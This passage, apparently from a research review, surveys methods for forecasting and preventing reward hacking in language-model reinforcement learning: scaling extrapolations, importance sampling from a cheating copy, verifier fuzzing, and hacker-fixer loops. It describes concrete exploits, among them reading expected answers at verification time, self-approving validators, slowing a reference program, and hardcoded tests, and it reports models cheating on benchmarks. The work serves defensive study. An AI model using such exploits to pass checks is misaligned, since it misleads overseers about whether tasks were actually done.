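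A small run may lack the pressure that comes from varied tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours *reward-seeking*, meaning that an AI model reasons about how to get reward instead of doing things that happen to earn it. In the toy model, more diverse training tasks let reward-seeking dominate from a rarer start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. If real training behaves similarly, a trait could die out in a pilot on a few environments but take over in a run on thousands.

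### When small runs are a good guide

SimHack was tested under very favourable conditions. The small and large models trained on the same tasks, both already used the exploit, and a reliable detector labelled every rollout. The detector matters because outcomes in the "other" category don't affect later behaviour in the simulation. If the detector mistook an exploit for an ordinary failure, that exploit could never take over in the simulation, even if training was reinforcing it. The simulator also learns separate numbers for each task, so it can't make forecasts for tasks that weren't in the reference runs.

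The accuracy figures come from one loophole in programming tasks. Deng and colleagues tried a second loophole, in which the policy could hardcode the example tests, but for that one compared simulated and real runs with only one recipe. The rollouts were also at most 1,536 tokens long, compared with more than 100,000 in Xiaomi's run. An exploit that takes many tool calls may spread differently from one that takes a few lines of code.

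Both models belonged to the Qwen3 family. The forecast depends heavily on how readily hacking spreads from one problem to another, and EleutherAI found that it spreads more readily in GPT-OSS models. A simulator fitted to small Qwen runs would therefore probably predict that hacking starts later in a GPT-OSS model than it actually does.

Rankings can change even within a family. Prime Intellect tried three prompts on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and recorded when "silver" took off:

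| Extra instruction in the prompt | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Do not write about metals | Step 41 | Step 53 |
| You may optimize for any scoring pattern | Step 51 | Not within 100 steps |
| None | Step 64 | Step 66 |

The prompt that tried to forbid the subject was the worst on both models. But a developer who used the small model's results to pick the safest prompt would have added no extra instruction, even though giving permission to optimize worked better on the larger model. With so few runs, the difference in ranking could be due to chance.

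Before relying on a forecast, a developer can test it by fitting the simulator to the smallest model, predicting the onset of hacking in a middle-sized model they can afford to train, and then training that model to check. Going from 0.6 billion to 200 billion parameters would take about three jumps of the size that Deng and colleagues tested. Each intermediate run would show whether hacking still grows and spreads at the same rates, and if it doesn't, the developer can refit the simulator before the next jump.

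## Can one predict how capable a model must be to find an exploit?

Researchers can make rough predictions over short ranges, and only for an exploit that someone has already described. Deng and colleagues forecast a takeover from small runs in which the policy already used the exploit. If the small models never use it, a developer has no such data to extrapolate from and must estimate how much more capable a policy has to become before the exploit appears. One way is to measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect and extrapolate the trend. Another is to train small models on the skill the exploit requires and see how close they are to acquiring it. A developer can also extrapolate from the riskiest tasks in a small sample to the riskiest in a large one.

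### An exploit with three steps

Suppose an exploit requires the policy to find a hidden file, work out its format and write a program that reads the answers from it. If the policy succeeds at each step with probability $s$, independently of the others, the whole exploit succeeds with probability $s^3$. Doubling $s$ therefore makes the exploit eight times as likely.

| Success at each step | Success of the whole exploit | Expected hacks in 20,000 rollouts |
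|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.02 |
| 2% | 8 in a million | 0.16 |
| 4% | 64 in a million | 1.3 |
| 8% | 0.05% | 10 |
| 16% | 0.4% | 82 |
| 32% | 3.3% | 655 |
| 64% | 26% | 5,243 |

The skill at each step improves at a steady pace from row to row. A developer who only counts hacks would see none in the first two rows, perhaps one in the third, and then what looks like a sudden jump.

The separate steps are much easier to measure than the complete hack. If each step succeeds 2 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts at one step should give about 20 successes, whereas the developer would need about 125,000 full rollouts to expect one complete hack. To test the second step alone, the developer gives the policy the hidden file and asks about its format.

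Multiplying the three average rates can still give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose the policy succeeds at each step 20 percent of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. The average for each step is 2 percent, so multiplying the averages predicts 8 hacks in a million rollouts, but the true rate is 800 in a million. The developer has to multiply the rates within each task and then average the results across tasks. This estimate also measures only ability, because the test prompts the policy to take each step, while in training it would have to start looking for the file unprompted.

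The skill needed to find an exploit also depends on the number of rollouts. A pilot of 20,000 rollouts produces one hack on average when $s$ is 3.7 percent. A target run with a thousand times as many rollouts produces one on average when $s$ is only 0.37 percent. So the exploit can turn up in a larger run even if the policy is no more capable than the pilot's.

### Does the ability jump, or only the score?

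*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test with three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

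Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, it gets all $L$ digits of an answer right with probability of roughly $p^L$, the same calculation as for the three-step exploit but with $L$ steps. When they gave partial credit for the same GPT-3 outputs, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

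Other jumps remain even when the scoring is smooth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on two knowledge tests with the probability the model gave the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models of the same size that differed only in their random seed. Even with a smooth score, the models split into a group that could do a task and a group that couldn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to for the task. According to a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of score explains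 some reported jumps but not all.

A smooth score can help predict a jump in reward hacking but can't prevent it, because the verifier usually gives either full reward or none. If the skill depends on the random seed, one can forecast only the share of models of a given size that will have it. A developer with one small model at each size would learn little about that share. The sharp rises in hacking between model sizes in earlier experiments could reflect either all-or-nothing reward or differences between seeds.

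### Measuring success rates near zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a forecast from successes that ordinary tests would record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until $r$ of them pass, with $r$ usually 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question and fitted the curve

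$$P(N)=\exp(-cN^{-\alpha}),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The three-step exploit can follow the same curve, because cubing the formula just replaces $c$ with $3c$.

They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion:

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
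| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.31% | 0.26% |

For questions that the small models almost never passed, Hu and colleagues used the probability that the models gave to a known correct answer. The predictions are impressive, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the fit.

The curve also failed on eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns. On five, success grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models did not pass once in 100,000 attempts, so the curve could not be fitted. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. They tested this only loosely, by showing that a curve with two such mechanisms fits better.

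In an invented example, a policy can reach an exploit by two routes, with success rates of $\exp(-10N^{-0.1})$ and $\exp(-20N^{-0.5})$, where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. At 1 and 2 billion, nearly all successes come from the first route, so a curve fitted to those two sizes predicts a success rate of about 0.2 percent at 100 billion. The actual rate would be about 14 percent, almost all from the second route.

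Hu and colleagues also prove that the fitted curve has the opposite error, predicting too much success, when a task's steps improve at different speeds. This happens because progress slows as the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. A developer who knows that an exploit has several steps but not how many routes lead to it can't tell whether the forecast is likely to be too high or too low.

### Bringing the threshold forward

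Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with models that do no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves the point at which models start to succeed towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described a model's accuracy by

$$\text{accuracy}=A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C .$$

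$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, which is lower for better models, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $B$ is the accuracy of guessing. $E(D)$ is the loss at which a model first beats guessing, and $A$ sets how fast accuracy rises as loss falls below that threshold. $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ set how the threshold changes with more examples.

If $k=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ and $C=1.70$, models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples start to succeed when their loss falls to 2.05, and models fine-tuned on 100 examples start to succeed when it falls to 1.93. Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.90 can observe both thresholds. Extending the formula to 5 examples, about as many as a prompt might contain, gives a threshold of 1.78 for a model with no fine-tuning.

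Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the best checkpoints from the fit to see how early the prediction would still have worked:

| Benchmark | Compute to reach the ability, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
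|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If training data grows in proportion to model size, four times the compute trains a model only twice as large. A pilot model a tenth of the target's size would therefore be well outside the tested range. Snell and colleagues made one bolder forecast, for hard programming problems that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 almost never solved. They put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

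To use the method on an exploit, a developer would fine-tune copies of several small models on different numbers of worked examples, then discard the copies. The result would apply only to models trained on similar text. When Snell and colleagues compared two series of models that differed only in their training data, one reached the MMLU threshold earlier than the other.

The forecast would also cover only what a model *can* do when given the task. Thaman found that making a task harder to do honestly makes hacking more common, so even a fixed flaw has no single capability level at which models begin to exploit it.

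More recently, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used internal changes that come before particular abilities to predict when those abilities would appear in individual training runs. A rule based on training loss alone could rank the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe claims success only for small models and for named abilities whose internal precursor is known, and most exploits have no known precursor.

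### From a thousand tasks to a hundred thousand

A policy may be able to use an exploit on only a few of its training tasks, and a pilot with a small sample of tasks may leave those out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the same problem for chatbots, whose developers test thousands of prompts before users send billions. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test prompt, the probability $p$ that the model would respond with a given harmful behaviour. They converted it to a score,

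$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line, $a\psi+b$, with a negative slope $a$. Setting that share to 1 in $n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In the following made-up example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the line supplies the rest:

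| One prompt in | Score exceeded | Chance of the behaviour on that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In their main test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, though some much larger misses raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and counted how many contained the harmful information. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether any prompt would produce that information in more than half of its answers.

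All of these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They show that this happens when the large set contains a rare kind of input that the small set lacks, because the line then describes only the common kinds. A better formula won't help if behaviour on common inputs carries little information about behaviour on rare ones.

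Training environments seem likely to have this problem. A developer can't learn from a thousand ordinary coding tasks how the policy will behave on one whose builders left a solution in a cache. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the line, which made forecasts much more accurate in a simple grid game and in language models. But this training changes the policy, and a developer wants to know what the original would do.

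The forecast also applies only to one fixed model. It can estimate how many tasks a particular policy would have to be given before it reliably hacks one of them, but not how capable another policy would have to be to find an exploit. To estimate that, a developer would have to fit the line at several model sizes and also extrapolate how its slope and position change with size, which neither study tried.

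### Sampling from a copy that cheats

Both PassUntil and the tail forecast require estimates of very small probabilities, and ordinary sampling makes these expensive. *Importance sampling* is a standard way to reduce the cost. It draws samples from a second model that shows the behaviour often, then corrects for the difference:

$$\hat p=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)} .$$

Here $y_i$ is one of $m$ samples, $E_i$ is 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are its probabilities under the original and second models. If the second model always cheats, but each of its answers is 100,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 1 in 100,000.

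Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the second model by adjusting the original's internal activity so that it refused harmful requests less often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also found that a harmless rewording of one request raised a model's chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. An estimate from a pilot run of how rare an exploit is may therefore be wrong for the target run if the prompt changes.

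EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacking in its April 2026 tests of GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems with flawed verifiers. Its method, *reasoning interpolation*, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems with exploitative solutions, but leave out any reasoning.
2. Let this copy reason before it answers. In about a third of cases it still cheats, and its reasoning usually shows that it means to.
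3. Give the original model the first few words of that reasoning and let it continue.
4. Count how often it cheats, and weight each success by how likely the original model was to begin that way by itself.

Nobody trained the copy's reasoning directly, so it should still sound like the original model's, and it largely did. The original model assigned a much higher probability to the copy's opening words than to similar openings from Claude or a fine-tuned Qwen model.

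EleutherAI then compared the estimates with the exploit rates it measured by plain sampling at successive checkpoints, as the model learned to cheat:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The later ones were roughly right, although they were not valid probabilities, but by then plain sampling would have found the exploits easily. The method failed early because most of the first exploits were accidental, while the copy's prefixes began with an intention to cheat. Angell and colleagues had an easier problem because their altered model presumably gave harmful answers similar to the original's.

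Using an estimate this low to approve a run is dangerous. In a target run of 10 million rollouts, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies 0.03 exploits, while the measured rate implies about 2,900.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a 10 percent rate. It evaluated each method by AUC, the chance that an exploit that later emerged gets a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reasoning interpolation had an AUC of 0.90 with data up to about checkpoint 5 and 1.00 with data up to about checkpoint 14. At the same two points, prefixes written by Claude had AUCs of 0.27 and 0.52, and the log-probability of ready-made exploits, the simplest smooth quantity to track, had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

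Four types of exploit never appeared in plain sampling before checkpoint 25. In three, the program reads the expected answers while the verifier runs, and in the fourth it supplies its own validator, which approves everything. Importance sampling gave the four together a small positive probability from the first checkpoint. That estimate went from about 2 in a trillion to 7 in 100,000 and back down to 9 in 100 million before coming close to the measured rate at checkpoint 25. The method therefore showed that these exploits were possible before plain sampling found any, but its early estimates were too unstable to show how rare they were.

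The slope's perfect score came from an easy test with only 16 cases. Exploits emerged in six and didn't in ten, and eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated material. The test therefore mostly measured whether the slope could distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from models that weren't. A developer would want to predict which exploits will emerge within a single run, and only two of the negative cases tested that.

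EleutherAI had used reinforcement learning in its earlier experiments, but here it trained the model on examples of other exploits, which gave a steadier curve at lower cost. This change could greatly affect the trend, because such examples push a model towards cheating whether or not it has ever cheated successfully. In reinforcement learning, an exploit's estimated probability might instead stay flat until the model happens to find it, and so give no warning.

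### Someone has to name the exploit

All of these forecasts require someone to have identified the exploit first. Splitting an exploit into steps requires knowing the steps, and fine-tuning requires worked examples. Jones and colleagues needed a description of the behaviour before they could measure its probability. EleutherAI trained its copy on the same types of exploit that it then tried to predict, and warns that a model may find others that nobody is monitoring.

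A developer could avoid some of this by using a broader label. They could count every program that passes the proxy tests but fails a stricter set, without knowing how any of them did it, and extrapolate the total. But the total reflects exploits that small models already use, like the first route in the two-route example, so an exploit that only a larger model can carry out doesn't affect the trend until it appears.

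A forecast is also often unnecessary once a developer has identified an exploit, because the developer can remove the flaw behind it. For example, a developer who had thought of the leftover cache that Cursor's policy exploited could have removed it. Forecasts are therefore most useful for flaws that developers know about but can't easily remove, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers if they are persuasive enough.

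## Can a stronger optimizer find the exploits before training does?

Yes, a stronger optimizer can find many exploits before training does, often with few resources, but a search that finds nothing proves much less. Forecasts work only for exploits that someone has already described, whereas an attack on the reward can reveal new ones. In a *stress test*, the developer searches for bad behaviour that scores well, using more optimization than the policy will apply. The developer no longer tries to make the pilot resemble the target run. If the attacker is stronger than the policy in every way that matters, the attack should find any exploit the policy could learn before training does, while there is still time to repair the reward.

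### Ways to be stronger than the policy

An attacker can have several advantages over the policy, and each helps with a different kind of exploit:

| Advantage | Exploits it can reveal |
|---|---|
| More samples | Rare ones that the policy can already carry out |
| Direct search over outputs | Wrong outputs that the verifier accepts but a model would seldom write |
| Access to the verifier's code | Flaws in particular checks, which an outsider would have to guess |
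| An instruction to cheat | Ones within the model's ability that it isn't inclined to use |
| A more capable model | Ones that need knowledge or planning the policy lacks |
| Training as an attacker | Ones that become common only after many updates |

A very capable model can fail to find exploits if nobody asks it to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited ordinary successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68 percent of the tasks they compared, while the newer GPT-6 Astra cheated on none (test conditions varied somewhat between models). A developer who checked those tasks only by letting GPT-6 Astra attempt them normally would have missed flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited.

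Access to the verifier's code can matter more than an attacker's skill. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, studied KernelBench, where a model has to write a GPU program that runs faster than a reference program. In one task, attackers who could read the verifier noticed that slowing the reference program down would raise the measured speedup, and they did this twice. Attackers who couldn't read the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts.

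### Feeding the verifier wrong answers

A verifier's accuracy on a sample of ordinary outputs, which is the usual test, is a poor guide to its accuracy under optimization. The better of the two graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tested agreed with their reference panel 92 percent of the time on answers from an untrained model, but 15 to 21 percent of the new credit it gave during training was undeserved. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for phone-assistant tasks that agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 rollouts. They had to patch an initial version after a policy learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

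*Fuzzing* is a standard software test that feeds a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see what goes wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers before training:

1. Take a task with a known answer.
2. Generate outputs that are wrong in known ways, along with some correct ones in unusual formats.
3. Score each output with the verifier and with a stricter version of it.
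4. Count the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts and the correct ones that it rejects.
5. Add a check that closes the gap, then test again with new outputs.

Each output from the fuzzer is deliberately wrong, so the developer knows its true reward in advance. This avoids the main difficulty of judging a pilot, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to generate.

Ray tested three types of task. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, averaged here over ten random samples:

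| Task | Examples of wrong outputs | Wrong outputs per sample | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | Partial or contradictory answers | 120 | 83.2% |
| Tool calls in JSON, a structured text format | Wrong tool name or argument values | 500 | 86.9% |
| Short Python functions | Programs that pass only the visible tests | 100 | 55.7% |

The stricter verifiers accepted none of these outputs. A single check often rejected most of them. For maths, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the rate from 83 to 23 percent.

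The high rates don't show how common such flaws are, because Ray put the bugs there deliberately. The speed of the search is more informative. A program that saw only the scores found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. The search was easy, though, because the program chose from a fixed set of templates that already included exploits. Ray then trained a very simple policy, with one adjustable number per template, rather than a language model, on the buggy maths verifier. The policy's average reward reached 0.97, but only 17 percent of its answers were correct.

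A stress test can itself give false reassurance. Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, a widely used open-source validator, which accepted none of them because it failed to parse any. The test therefore never reached the checks it was supposed to examine. Ray recommends reporting the share of outputs the verifier could parse alongside the false-positive rate.

### Training a policy to attack

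A learned reward model has no list of rules to break, and nobody can say in advance which outputs it will wrongly favour. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a policy to find them. To recognize a bad answer without the true reward, they used disagreement between two reward models. Let $R_1$ be the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from another reward model, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If $R_1$ is higher than the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

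$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is about 10. Otherwise it earns much less. An answer that both models score at 1.5 earns the attacker $1.5-15=-13.5$. An answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the other model earns $0.5+20=20.5$. So the attacker learns to write answers that the target rates as fairly good and the other model rates as terrible.

Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues checked this using a third, larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers.

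The attacker started from a model with 8 billion parameters and was trained against reward models of 27, 70 and 340 billion. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher than an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. The success rates were 100, 83 and 79 percent, respectively. Each reward model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

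To compare the attacker with something close to a long pilot, Bukharin and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy on each reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only 18 to 24 percent of its answers counted as successful attacks, because many were still good answers with small quirks. The policy trained to attack exposed the reward models' flaws much more reliably.

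To repair a reward model, they added about 1,000 of the attacks to its training data as examples of bad answers, retrained it and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Policies could be trained safely for longer on the model that survived the attack, but not indefinitely.

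An attack based on disagreement can't find errors that both reward models share. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on reward models repaired in this way. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of programming answers that gamed the tests fell from 57 to 36 percent. They attribute the remaining gaming to biases in the data used to train both reward models. Their own method trains an attacker against a detector that uses the reward model's internal activity, then lowers the reward for answers the detector flags. This reduced the rate to 18 percent, still far above the 4 percent before reinforcement learning.

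### Alternating attack and repair

Repairing a verifier once rarely makes it secure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a benchmark's code and writes exploits for it. The agent earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. A second agent then patched the flaws, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when the first agent tried again, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had problems that only a redesign could fix, such as running the agent being tested and the evaluator in the same process.

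Luo and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. They patched tasks in which an agent could reach information it was not supposed to have. The recorded exploits then failed, but in one case the information was still available by another route. They therefore recommend testing each repair with new attempts as well as a replay of the recorded exploit.

The method that Zhong and colleagues call a *hacker-fixer loop* automates these rounds:

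1. A *hacker* model gets up to three tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code.
2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* model edits the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. A *solver* model attempts the task honestly. If its solution fails, the loop discards the edit.
4. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times or the budget runs out.

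Gemini 3 Flash filled all three roles, except on KernelBench, where a fixed reference solution replaced the solver. Zhong and colleagues then tested the results with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the verifier but in some attacks received a description of a publicly known exploit. Terminal Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Attempts that passed the verifier | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
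|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without one | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair on one task protects the others, and the fixers passed their repairs on to each other. The Terminal Bench tasks vary much more, and some can't be repaired. For instance, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container the result looks the same as simple deletion.

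### When repairs reject honest work

The loop's final verifier rejected every honest attempt on KernelBench, which the 98 percent figure for honest attempts after the repairs doesn't show. The fixers had blocked a standard way of submitting GPU programs, and nobody noticed because the reference solution doesn't use it. Zhong and colleagues had to show a fixer the rejected solutions and ask it to relax the rules. Honest attempts then passed again, and attacks still failed.

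They applied the same relaxation to an earlier verifier, from the fifth round, and got a very different result. Before the change, no honest attempt passed, and no attack without a known exploit succeeded. Afterwards, 98 percent of honest attempts passed, but so did 61 percent of the attacks. The earlier verifier had looked secure only because it rejected everything, so an attack success rate means little without the pass rate for honest work.

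On Terminal Bench, where a solver did check each repair, the share of honest attempts that the verifiers accepted still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task about debugging a statistical model, a new test rejected solutions that added regularization, a common and legitimate technique. Some of the newly rejected attempts may have been wrong solutions that the old tests let through.

Rejecting honest work can also make training more likely to favour the remaining exploits. By Bottman and Oblomkov's simple rule, training tends to favour honesty when an honest attempt earns more on average than the exploit. A drop from 76 to 65 percent cuts the average reward for honest attempts by about a seventh, while an exploit that survives the repair earns as much as before. On tasks where no honest attempt passes after the repair, only exploits can earn the reward for passing.

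### Can a weaker model prepare for a stronger one?

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences built with a weaker model hold against stronger ones. They began with an audit of 1,860 tasks from five collections. Three frontier models received only the task and an instruction to cheat, without the verifier's code. They produced 3,632 successful hacks across 409 environments, or 22 percent of the tasks. Many tasks allowed several unrelated exploits. (The June paper by Zhong and colleagues gives the same number of hacks but counts 323 environments out of 1,968, apparently because it merged overlapping tasks differently.)

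They then repaired environments in two stages. First they separated the verifier from the agent, so that only the files the agent was supposed to produce reached a clean sandbox for scoring. Then they ran a hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds. Each repair had to pass a review, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and allow a new solver to complete the task. For Terminal Bench, the hacker and fixer used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the results when the stronger Claude Opus 5 made three attempts of each kind at 102 tasks:

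| Type of attempt | Passed, original | Passed, after separation | Passed, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Across Terminal Bench and two other collections, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without extra information. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, or 68 percent. Attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also became much less successful. These results show that a weaker model can make a reward harder for a stronger one to exploit.

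When Zeng and colleagues hid the verifier's code from the weaker hacker, the finished environments were much easier to exploit. Opus 5 broke them in 91 percent of attempts when it could read the code. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also helped. Collecting up to 15 attacks before making a single repair left Opus 5's success rate at 83 percent, compared with 63 percent for the full loop with the same kind of checks on honest solutions.

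The process cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in model fees, excluding some calls. At that price, a developer could run it on 5,000 environments for about $7,000, a tiny fraction of what Xiaomi spent on its reinforcement learning run.

### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker, with particular information and a limited number of tries, did not find an exploit. On the repaired KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 failed in all 159 attempts without extra information, but it succeeded in 81 percent of attempts when it could read the verifier's code. The repaired tasks still had flaws, and Opus 5 had only lacked the information to find them.

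A policy in training falls between these two attackers. It usually can't read the verifier's code, but it may get a score for each of several million rollouts, whereas each attacker had three tries per task. The coding models that learned to predict their verifier's decisions did so from scores alone, so a developer shouldn't assume that a policy will learn no more about the verifier than an outsider would. An attack with access to the code is the more cautious test, but even that can miss exploits if the attacker has too few tries or too little skill.

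A failed attack can still be much better evidence than a clean pilot. Before the repairs, Opus 5 exploited these same KernelBench tasks in 93 percent of attempts without extra information. That result is a positive control showing that the attacker could and would cheat, so its later failure suggests that the repairs removed the flaws it had been using. The failure is weaker evidence that no harder-to-find flaws remain.

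With access to the code, Opus 5 succeeded in 96 percent of attempts on Terminal Bench before the loop, 77 percent after two rounds, 73 percent after five, 67 percent after ten and 63 percent after fifteen. If each round still lowers the success rate by a few percentage points, exploits remain. A developer who stops because the budget has run out should report the result differently from one who stops because the attacker keeps failing.

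### When no stronger model exists

A company training its most capable model has no stronger one to search the reward for exploits first. Even if the attacker starts out as capable as the policy, the policy may surpass it during training. Zhong and colleagues think the problem is smaller when the two come from the same generation, because they should be able to find similar exploits, and they suggest updating the attacker regularly. The developer can also give a weaker attacker the code, more tries and an instruction to cheat. Training can still produce exploits that the attacker missed, as it did in Xiaomi's run after the company's agent could find no more.

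Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, compared repairs made before training with repairs made during it. They trained Qwen3-4B for 160 steps on 256 programming tasks with eight kinds of flaw. With no repairs, the policy hacked in an average of 36.9 percent of rollouts over the run, mostly after step 72. In another run, they first probed the tasks with the initial policy and repaired whatever it exploited. This fixed only 9 tasks, and the policy hacked in 37.2 percent of rollouts, so an attacker no stronger than the initial policy did almost nothing to prevent hacking when used this way.

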